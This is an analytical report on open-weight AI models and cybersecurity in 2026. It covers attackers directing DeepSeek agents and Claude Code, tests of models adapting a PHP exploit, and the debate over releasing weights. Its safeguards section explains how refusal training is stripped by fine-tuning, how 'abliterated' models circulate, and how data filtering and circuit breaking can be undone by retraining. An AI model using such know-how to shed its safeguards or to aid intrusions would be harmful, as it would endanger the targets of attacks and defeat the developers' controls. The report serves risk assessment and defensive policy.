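The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make intrusions more effective and efficient, and that the spread of open-source and commercial models will lower the barrier for a wider range of attackers. The agency has access to secret intelligence, but its forecast doesn't separate the effect of downloadable models from that of models sold as a service.

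iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes one of the better-documented closed-model cases, an operation that carried out more than 900 successful exploits and collected passwords and access keys on a large scale. The operator used Claude Code for the ordinary work of understanding and repairing the attack software. The software, not Claude, did the scanning and exploitation, using a flaw for which a patch had been available since December 2025.

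In the most detailed open-weight case, the model had a larger role but less success. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the records of a Chinese-speaking attacker who directed DeepSeek through an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that after one instruction over the messaging service Telegram, the agent searched for targets, downloaded public exploits and tried them without further orders.

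The agent failed every time. In a session from May 2026, it listed 84 servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and found one with a vulnerable version, but the exploit required a setting that this server didn't use. The agent then switched to n8n, an automation tool. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the agent probed about 40 systems and found three with vulnerable versions, but couldn't attack any of the three, again because of how their owners had configured them. More than 50 further targets had the same protection.

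The attacker had more success working manually. Unit 42 confirmed three data thefts, although elsewhere it describes commands run on 11 other systems and does not reconcile the two counts. DeepSeek saved the attacker many hours of choosing targets, which Unit 42 considers significant. But DeepSeek used only exploits that other people had written, so the case doesn't show that attackers were using open-weight models to find or exploit new flaws.

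State-linked groups may be further along. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, told The Straits Times that such groups in China had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI (*China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*). It named one group that used DeepSeek to write exploit code and another that used it to map a company's internet domains. The increase may have other causes, since TeamT5 can't observe how many attacks the groups would have made without AI. Its researchers had seen no attacks that used Kimi K3, which they believe is too expensive for hackers to run. If they are right, attackers will often use a weaker model than the best one they could download.

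### Why open-weight misuse is harder to see

Anthropic and OpenAI can search their customers' requests for signs of an attack, connect several accounts to one operator and publish what they find. When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the only outside evidence may be the scan or exploit that reaches the victim. Investigators can rarely tell from this whether a model was involved, or which one.

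Investigators therefore depend heavily on attackers' mistakes. Unit 42 learned of the DeepSeek operation because the agent had started a file server that exposed its records to the internet. Even the password-theft operation that used Claude Code was discovered through an exposed server.

An example with invented detection rates shows how far this could distort the public record. Suppose 100 criminal groups use closed models and another 100 use open-weight ones. The closed models' developers catch 30 of the first hundred, and investigators find exposed servers belonging to 3% of the groups that no developer has caught. The public would then hear about roughly 32 closed-model cases and three open-weight ones, although misuse was equally common. Any large difference in detection rates would have a similar effect.

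Many people rent access to open-weight models from companies that host them, and these companies could look for misuse as Anthropic does. The exposed files in the DeepSeek case included keys for such services, so a provider may well have handled some of the attacker's requests. However, when Epoch AI's researchers presented their Firefox work as a security exercise, no provider, including Z.ai, blocked any of it.

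The shortage of reports is therefore weak evidence that open-weight misuse is rare, and it isn't evidence that misuse is common. Criminals may still prefer closed models because they are more capable or easier to use. GLM-5.3 had been available for only a few weeks when RUSI published its summary in September, so reports from that period mostly describe what attackers did with older models.

### The disclosures of October 2026

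Between 16 and 23 October, researchers and companies disclosed five serious security problems in widely used software and services. Sundararajan, in *Black October*, explains that security workers gave the month that name because the incidents came so close together. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* tracks what happened to each of them by the end of the month:

| Affected product | Repair or containment | Known attacks |
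|---|---|---|
| PHP (two flaws, together called PHP2Shell) | 21 October | Attackers took over 24 firewalls and a management server |
| Brotli, a compression library | 21 October | The US government confirmed attacks, with few details |
| Plex Media Server | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware |
| GitLab, a site for managing code | 21 October | None reported for this flaw |
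| Security certificates from eMudhra | 17 October | None confirmed |

AI had a clear part in the PHP discovery. The security company Calif found the flaws using its own experts and OpenAI's closed models. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found them separately, and Sundararajan says it used in-house models. Hacktron credits GPT-5.6 Sol with the first discovery and lists the GitLab exploits among those by researchers with access to leading closed models. The accounts of the PHP and GitLab discoveries don't credit any open-weight model. The eMudhra problem involved weak cryptographic keys rather than a programming error that a model might exploit.

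Details of the PHP flaws leaked before the fix was ready. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure, and doesn't know how the attacker obtained the details. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, citing The Guardian, reports that the UK took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws.

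Attempts were far more common than successes. A PHP2Shell exploit gives an attacker control only if it matches the target's exact version and configuration, so an exploit built for one server seldom works on another. Wiz saw no complete, successful attack in its monitoring data. The number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the first week, although nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one.

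The best-documented successful campaign took place on 23 and 24 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that the attackers had studied Palo Alto Networks' firewall software and prepared the exploit for nine versions of it. They selected 240 firewalls in four countries and took control of 24. Two of these belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and the attackers used them to reach a central management server, the 25th machine they compromised. The security company Dream reported the findings, and Unit 42 verified them.

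This campaign is also the clearest link between the October flaws and open-weight models. According to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*, Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code and configured other attack tools to use DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, and Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* describes AI's exact role as unclear. The attackers had both open and closed models available, so even proof that AI helped wouldn't show which type they had used.

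### Could open-weight models adapt the PHP exploit?

The security company Hacktron tested one possible reason for the small number of successful attacks. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, it gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different type of website. The models could reach the target only over the web, as a real attacker would.

| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
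|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (closed) | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Failed | Over 20 h | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Failed | Over 18 h | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed | Over 20 h | $4 |

Hacktron suggests that attackers have mostly had access to open-weight models, and that these models' limits may have helped prevent a wave of successful attacks. It also offers a simpler explanation, that many criminals have easier ways to make money than adapting a difficult exploit to one server at a time.

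One target and apparently one run per model are not much evidence. A model that succeeds in a third of its attempts would probably fail a single test. GLM-5.3 also spent about a quarter as much as Mythos 5.1, so an attacker with the same budget could have run it several times. Hacktron says open-weight models were similarly unhelpful in its internal work on other difficult exploits, which adds some support, but it has not published those results.

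The failure is compatible with GLM-5.3's success against Firefox. An attacker can install the version of the browser they are targeting and study every crash, but they can't look inside a remote server's memory and have to infer what happened from its replies. GLM-5.3 got code to run on a local copy of PHP but could not do the same on the remote target. This suggests that tests on private copies of software, including most exploit benchmarks, overstate what open-weight models can do to a server they can't inspect.

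### November

The disclosures continued, and closed models were again behind the prominent ones. An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in the Linux kernel that an attacker can trigger over the internet without logging in, and Claude wrote a working demonstration that took full control of some servers. Linux developers had fixed the flaw in mid-October, but Hackaday reported on 6 November that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major Linux distributors, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. One researcher found about 2.1 million servers with the relevant feature reachable from the internet, and signs that someone was searching for them. Nobody had yet reported large-scale attacks.

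The evidence for late November is much poorer. Lehrman wrote *An Open Letter to the FBI* (2026) to argue that ARTEX, an autonomous attack tool, is a disguised American operation, and the letter is not a reliable source for the wave of attacks it describes or for the FBI alert it quotes. As quoted, the alert, dated 13 November, states that Chinese models are the most common on attackers' consoles. That would be important official evidence of open-weight misuse if the quotation is accurate.

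Better evidence about October may take time to appear. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed compromises usually surface weeks or months later, once investigators finish their work. Even then, investigators will often need the attacker's own files to find out which model, if any, the attacker used.

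## Safeguards and staged release when weights are public

A developer can't see or stop someone who runs a downloaded model on private machines. Any protection therefore has to be built into the weights or take effect before release, and few of the measures that protect closed models work this way.

### Refusal training

Developers train most models to decline harmful requests. This training is one of several protections on a closed model, but anyone who holds the weights of an open-weight model can remove the refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people without the skill to do this can run a copy that someone else has altered and published. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which employs three of the eight authors.

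Further training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless data had this effect, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

A developer therefore has to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without refusals. Thinking Machines, which publishes the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no more help with cyberattacks or weapons than existing open-weight models. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss was a harder test because it also trained the model on hacking challenges. Such tests are still rare. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was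 the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in biology by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9% in the final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept nearly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training.

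O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with questions on harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguard they tested.

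This is a large improvement, but the attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that the computing is cheap, but argue that good training data would be harder to obtain. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for producing the public biology, chemistry and cyber materials that their own test came from.

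Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the missing data was easy to get. They trained models on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses, and the models became worse at predictions about viral proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. That model was 20 times as large as one with 150 million parameters, but restoring it took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing. Restoring a model the size of GLM-5.3 would probably cost far more, although the experiment is too small to show how much, and protein models may be a poor guide to language models.

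Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models.

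An attacker could train on medical text alone, without repeating the rest of pre-training, so undoing the filter wouldn't necessarily take 7,000 times as much computing. In Rathi and Radford's retraining tests, the filtered model was about ten times as resistant as one treated with a leading unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

*Position* (2026) warns that developers can also use filtering to suppress information about historical events or political viewpoints. Someone who filters a public text dataset can affect other developers' models without those developers knowing.

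### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on particular findings, such as which reagents and conditions make an experiment work, that a model learns from specific documents and would struggle to work out by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues similarly expect filtering to work well for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text, but poorly for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests.

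Exploit writing partly depends on facts too, such as how a particular browser arranges its memory. But much of it is reading code, predicting what the code will do and working out why it failed, which programmers also do every day. A developer who removed all the text that teaches these skills from the training data would have a poor coding model.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) encountered this overlap when it extended a method from biology to cybersecurity. The method inserts a special marker before hazardous sentences instead of deleting them. It recognised practical hacking text partly by processor instructions, register names and references to memory overflows, which are also common in ordinary writing about compilers and device drivers. General text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities in the biology work, but for cybersecurity the researchers also had to add harmless security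 text, because the model otherwise tended to refuse legitimate questions.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a filtering experiment on cyber in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds small removable modules to a model during pre-training and directs most of what the model learns about each sensitive subject into that subject's module. Deleting a module then removes much of the model's knowledge of that subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting modules worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data, and took one training run instead of five.

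For cybersecurity, however, the module held academic papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted other such papers. General programming code stayed in the main part of the model. The experiment shows that a developer can separate security literature from the rest of a model's knowledge, but not that doing so makes the model worse at writing exploits. The retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

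An earlier trial of GRAM on children's stories shows how much a model can learn about a subject from related material. Roland and colleagues removed all stories about deadlines from the training data. The filtered model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training, presumably because other stories teach most of the same language. Security and programming probably overlap in a similar way.

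Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because it lets a model build skill from practice as well as from text. A model that has never read about a type of flaw can still try inputs, observe which ones crash a program and earn a reward for them. Xiaomi's published vulnerability tasks allow this kind of practice.

Filtering out security text could still slow this down, because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on, and a model with less background knowledge will probably have fewer of them. But an attacker could train the model on the removed text or let it look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer, and manuals and published accounts of flaws could help a hacking agent in the same way.

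### Training that resists later changes

A developer can try to make a finished model hard to retrain, instead of keeping knowledge out of it. Tse and colleagues say the aim is to make removing a safeguard cost about as much as training the model again. They conclude that current methods fall far short of this, and that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such method, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. It worked about as well as filtering when they only questioned the models. Further training, even on unrelated text, quickly undid circuit breaking, whereas the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge. But circuit breaking did better when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, so the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses.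 No combination they tested held up when they both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Developers also lack a good way to measure how well a safeguard resists further training. One measure is the number of training steps it survives, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The total cost to an attacker, including data and expertise, would be a better measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers still find it hard to evaluate these safeguards reliably, so their effect on real attackers remains uncertain.

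### Classifiers, monitoring and hosting companies

As AISI points out, the classifiers, monitoring and bans that protect closed models all depend on control over access. Once the weights are public, a developer therefore can't apply these safeguards to every copy. It can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but users decide whether to run it. The classifier is still useful to a company that wants to prevent misuse by its own customers.

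Companies that host open-weight models are better placed to limit misuse, because they can check who their customers are and monitor what they do. GLM-5.3 needs expensive hardware, so many attackers would find it easier to rent access than to run the model themselves. Checks by hosts could therefore stop some misuse, particularly by less skilled attackers. Current checks may do little, since no provider blocked Epoch AI's work on the Firefox attack. Strict checks by some hosts would also push attackers to use other hosts or run compressed copies on their own machines.

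Researchers are also developing hidden marks that identify a model or its output. The marks could help trace an altered copy back to the original, although a determined user can remove them. They would have helped little with the intrusions of October 2026, because investigators often saw only the exploit and had no model to examine.

Encryption may eventually let a developer publish weights that run only with its permission. Tse and colleagues consider this promising in principle, but say nobody has yet shown it working on a model of the relevant size.

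### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for about two weeks of safety checks. According to Axios, the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during this time. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers. Tse and colleagues describe the order of release as partners first, then wider access through Z.ai's own service, and finally the weights.

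The delay did not cover GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already published that model's weights, while the larger model's were still to come. Anthropic later used Flash to combine two known flaws into a working attack. By 2 September, Hugging Face had recorded 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the larger model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

GLM-5.3's licence adds little protection. It is close to the standard MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model freely. Z.ai added a condition that companies selling access to models, with annual revenue above $10 billion, must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This covers the largest cloud companies but not smaller hosts, and criminals would ignore it. Flash has the standard MIT licence.

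Two weeks is enough time for security partners to find some flaws in their own products and for maintainers to fix the simplest ones. The two weeks also gave Z.ai a chance to cancel the release if the tests went badly. While the model ran only on Z.ai's servers, the company could monitor use and block users. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose this control once it published the weights.

The delay was short compared with the time repairs take. After the PHP disclosures in October, many organisations still had vulnerable machines exposed a week after a fix became available. Finding and fixing an unknown flaw takes longer. The unpublished Firefox flaw that GLM-5.3 found in Epoch AI's experiment stayed open until late October, about two months after the weights were released. That flaw may not have existed in August, so it doesn't prove that Z.ai's partners missed anything, but it does show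 that the model could exploit a flaw defenders had not yet fixed when anyone could already download it.

It is also unclear what the checks achieved. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of staged access, but they don't say what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result. Their framework also calls for a worst-case test, in which the developer retrains the model to be harmful before release, but they don't say whether GLM-5.3 was tested this way.

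### Restricted access to closed models

Anthropic began in a similar way with Claude Mythos Preview, giving a small group of trusted organisations early access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws before the model reached the public. Thinking Machines compares this with the established practice of privately telling a software company about a flaw and giving it time to ship a fix.

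*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's restrictions as temporary and those of Anthropic and OpenAI as permanent, because both American companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. The companies can also withdraw access from a customer who misuses a model, and improve their filters when someone bypasses them.

Registration leaves out some people who need the model. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library may not qualify or may not know how to apply. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model during a break-in. Z.ai's scanning offer was open to maintainers without special access, and after the release any defender could run GLM-5.3 privately.

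Restricted access also protects the public only until someone releases a comparable open-weight model. Going by ExploitBench, that took four to five months for Mythos Preview, and Z.ai's delay accounted for roughly two weeks of that time.

### The choices left to an open developer

A developer that decides a model is too dangerous can withhold the weights and offer the model only through its own service. It can still publish the weights later, but it can't take them back once it has. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending release when a model crosses a serious danger threshold. They would also set that threshold lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't rely on monitoring or filters after releasing the weights.

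A developer can withhold a model's weights and still let customers adapt the model by training it on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines sells a service of this kind, called Tinker. The provider can see what customers are doing and stop them. This keeps many of the benefits of open weights, but customers have to send their data to the provider, which can change its terms or close the service.

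CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests a middle course in which verified users could obtain some weights for approved purposes. However, each user would hold a complete copy, so a single leak would have the same effect as a public release.

A developer that delays a release can tie it to a result instead of a date. It might wait until the maintainers of the most important software have fixed the flaws that the model found, or until outside testers have retrained the model and measured what it can do. Thinking Machines proposes to widen access at each stage only when the evidence supports it, but has not yet decided what evidence would be enough. But a long delay also keeps the model from defenders who can't get access to a closed one.

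A developer can release a weaker version by publishing a smaller model. MiMo-V2.6-Flash was much weaker than Pro at writing exploits, so publishing only Flash would have withheld much of that ability. Publishing a strong model with less post-training offers weaker protection, because others can try to add the post-training themselves. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 by post-training alone, and anyone with enough money and expertise could have tried the same with GLM-5.2's public weights. A developer could also use a method such as GRAM to remove a security module before release and keep it for vetted users. Further experiments would first need to show that this removes the ability to write exploits as well as knowledge of the literature.

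Finally, before releasing the model, a developer can use it to look for flaws in widely used software and warn the maintainers. Fixing those flaws leaves attackers with fewer targets, even after they have the weights and have removed every other safeguard. The benefit depends on how quickly people can act on the warnings. If a developer sent hundreds of reports to a team as small as the PHP Foundation's two weeks before a release, the team would have little time to check them, let alone fix the flaws.

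## Arguments over releasing the weights

Publishing a model's weights adds to the danger only if attackers can then do something they couldn't do before. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess it for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or share open models.

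### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to identify the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, judge how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those studies hadn't shown that open models increased the dangers they described, though the dangers may still be real.

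One of their examples was the automated search for software flaws. The table compares their answers with those for a newer case, an open-weight model that is as good at writing exploits as a closed model released five months earlier.

| Step | Searching for flaws, February 2024 | The newer case, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws | The same attackers can also have exploits written |
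| Risk without open models | Attackers have fuzzers and free attack tools | They also have filtered closed models and weaker open-weight ones |
| Defences without open models | Layered protection, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | The same, plus up to five months of searching with the closed model |
| Evidence of added risk | No known successful use by criminals | Working exploits in tests, few confirmed cases in real attacks |
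| Ease of adapting | Language models also improve fuzzing and monitoring | Good where updates are quick, poor elsewhere |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and use them, and stronger models don't upset the balance | The first holds only for defenders who can use the closed model |

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from open models as low for finding software flaws. They rated it as considerable for sexual images altered without consent, because people had already used open models to make many of them and defences were weak.

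The low rating no longer follows in the newer case, and a single estimate of marginal risk would hide the differences between defenders. A large company that spent five months using the closed model to search its products for vulnerabilities may have little to fear from the release, but a volunteer who maintains a small library gets the new tool on the same day as the criminals.

The estimate also depends on what was already available. If anyone could buy access to the closed model, releasing the weights adds privacy, freedom from filters and the chance to retrain it. If only selected defenders could use it, as with Mythos Preview, most criminals gain the whole ability. But if another open-weight model is already as good, they gain almost nothing.

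The harm a release adds also depends on what rivals would have released later. Suppose a release allows 40 more successful intrusions a month, and a rival would have published an equal model three months later. The release then adds about 120 intrusions. But if every developer reasons this way, they can justify a large total increase in small steps. Ten releases that each increase successful intrusions by 10% over the one before would together multiply intrusions by 2.6.

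Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the benefits with the risk, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers.

### The July letter in favour of open weights

The public argument peaked in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to matching leading American models. PPC Land reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. The letter had more than 70 signatories within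 days and more than 270 by 3 August.

Many signatories, including chip makers and companies that host models, would profit from wider use of open models. But the list also includes Mozilla and GitLab, which have to fix the flaws such models find in their software. They signed before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so their signatures don't show what they thought of a model with its abilities.

The signatories argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that it wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, not just the few organisations with access to a restricted model. The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates this need, because closed models' filters obstructed the investigation.

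Vetted access to a closed model could meet much of the same need without giving the model to attackers. But it would have to reach small teams quickly, and it can't help a company that isn't allowed to send its data to an outside service. Attackers and defenders with the same tools may also get different results, because an attacker can use a flaw at once while a defender has to fix it and get the fix installed.

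*Outsiders can inspect the model.* The signatories say that open weights let many researchers find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards. Much of what is known about reinforcement learning, including the comparisons of base and trained models, depends on this access. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat.

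However, the weights give researchers only part of the information they need. Nobody outside Z.ai can tell from GLM-5.3's weights whether the company trained it on exploitation tasks. The comparison with open-source software also fails when someone finds a problem, because users of a faulty program want the repaired version, while an attacker who has a model with weak safeguards will keep it after the developer publishes a safer one.

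*Open weights make power less concentrated.* A few companies that control the best models can set prices, decide which uses are acceptable and cut off customers, and governments can force them to do so. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it first shut both down worldwide. An organisation running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept its access. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current approach to restriction excessive and probably counterproductive for security.

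Open weights spread control over the use of models more than control over their production. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce concentration in chips and computing, and only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. Users who depend on free releases also risk losing access to new models if those companies stop publishing them.

*Others will publish anyway.* If a rival is about to release an equal model, withholding one deprives defenders of it and delays attackers only briefly. The signatories warn more generally that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. But the argument that others will publish doesn't help the first developer to reach a new level of ability. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3, the nearest open-weight rival in Z.ai's comparison, scored 32.2%. Nobody had closed that gap, though Z.ai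 could argue that someone eventually would have.

### The case for restriction

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He rejected a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He asked instead for limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that critics had accused the company of trying to protect its closed models from competition. Compulsory testing would also apply to Anthropic, although a large company can afford it more easily than a small one.

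Developers can't take back weights once they release them, so waiting has value if the danger is uncertain and testing will soon reduce that uncertainty. The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason to worry less about cybercrime when weights are released. It predicts that criminals will do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but argues that society can respond to this harm as it appears, unlike an AI takeover that comes without warning. The argument is persuasive for thefts and scams that victims notice quickly, but less so for spying, which victims may not notice for months. The response also can't include taking back the model.

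CAISI confirms that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests.

Supporters of open weights reply that attackers can also get past closed models' safeguards, and that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developers of closed models can't easily recognise misuse, because many customers look for security flaws as part of legitimate work. Even so, a filter that stops most attempts and a company that can ban accounts make an attacker's work harder, and a downloaded model has no equivalent of either.

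*Patching is slow.* On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the open-weight model due at the end of that month would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3's launch page, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. He expected AI to expose long-standing flaws in companies' systems, and urged companies to look for them at once. OpenAI had signed the July letter three weeks earlier, and his warning is compatible with it because he did not ask for restrictions. OpenAI sells the tools he recommends, so his advice also favours the company.

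Brockman gives his own website as an example. GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, except for one email setting that it introduced in stages. The site was simple and he controlled all of it. A hospital or power company may have to test a change for weeks and wait for several suppliers, even after AI has written the fix. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn says the hard part that remains is deployment.

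Slow patching is a good reason to give defenders a head start, but it doesn't determine how long the head start should be. The same reason applies to closed models, since a flaw that GPT-5.6 Sol finds needs fixing just as urgently.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the boldest claim for the other side. He had been more cautious in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he admitted that an open model of that strength posed a harder case than the earlier alarms about GPT-4 had, because computer systems were already vulnerable.

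In the autumn he went further and wrote that if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that there would have been more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same level. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign of unusual harm. He contrasted this with the podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

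Lambert returned to the claim on 30 October, after that month's run of serious disclosures. He still largely stands by it, but says he is nervous about it and is not a cybersecurity expert. He accepts that he should have explained what "fine" meant. He now describes an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, which he distinguishes from public infrastructure ceasing to work. He treats reports of overworked incident responders as a sign that the system is coping. His newsletter was a signatory to the July letter.

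The main problem with his argument is timing. GLM-5.3's weights appeared in late August, after selected defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers the same model before most of that work was done. A quiet September is therefore some evidence about releasing such a model after defenders have had a head start, but much weaker evidence about releasing it without one.

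GLM-5.3 also probably did not fully match Mythos Preview. Their results on ExploitBench were close, but GLM-5.3 was further behind on Epoch AI's broader index. And a month is a short time to look for harm, because victims often discover an intrusion much later and may never learn which model the attacker used.

The October disclosures don't refute Lambert either. The accounts of how researchers found the PHP and GitLab flaws mention closed models, not open-weight ones. Lambert's opponents rarely say how much damage would count as a disaster, or when it would happen by, which makes their warnings hard to test. Britain took 32 government services offline in October, mostly as a precaution. Under Lambert's revised definition, that falls between technology companies working harder and infrastructure failing.

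His more modest claim, that the release of GLM-5.3 brought no sudden collapse, fits the public record, but the evidence can't support his stronger claim about April.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Kapoor and colleagues see a natural advantage for attackers, who need only one usable flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can read private code, search it for flaws before releasing it, and watch their own systems for signs of an attack.

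A simple calculation shows how these advantages offset each other. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and one search with a certain model has a 50% chance of finding each flaw. If the defender and the attacker each search once, independently, each flaw has a 25% chance of being missed by the defender and found by the attacker. The chance that this happens with at least one of the ten flaws is 94%. If the defender searches five times before the attacker starts, that chance falls to about 15%. Having the same model as the attacker is therefore not enough to protect the defender, but searching first and repeatedly can greatly reduce the danger.

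The defender's advantage from equal tools could be larger than calculated if the model always overlooks the same flaws, because the attacker's search would then find nothing new. It could also be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the defender fixes every flaw immediately, which few can do. As defenders find and fix more flaws, attackers also have more published fixes to study, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

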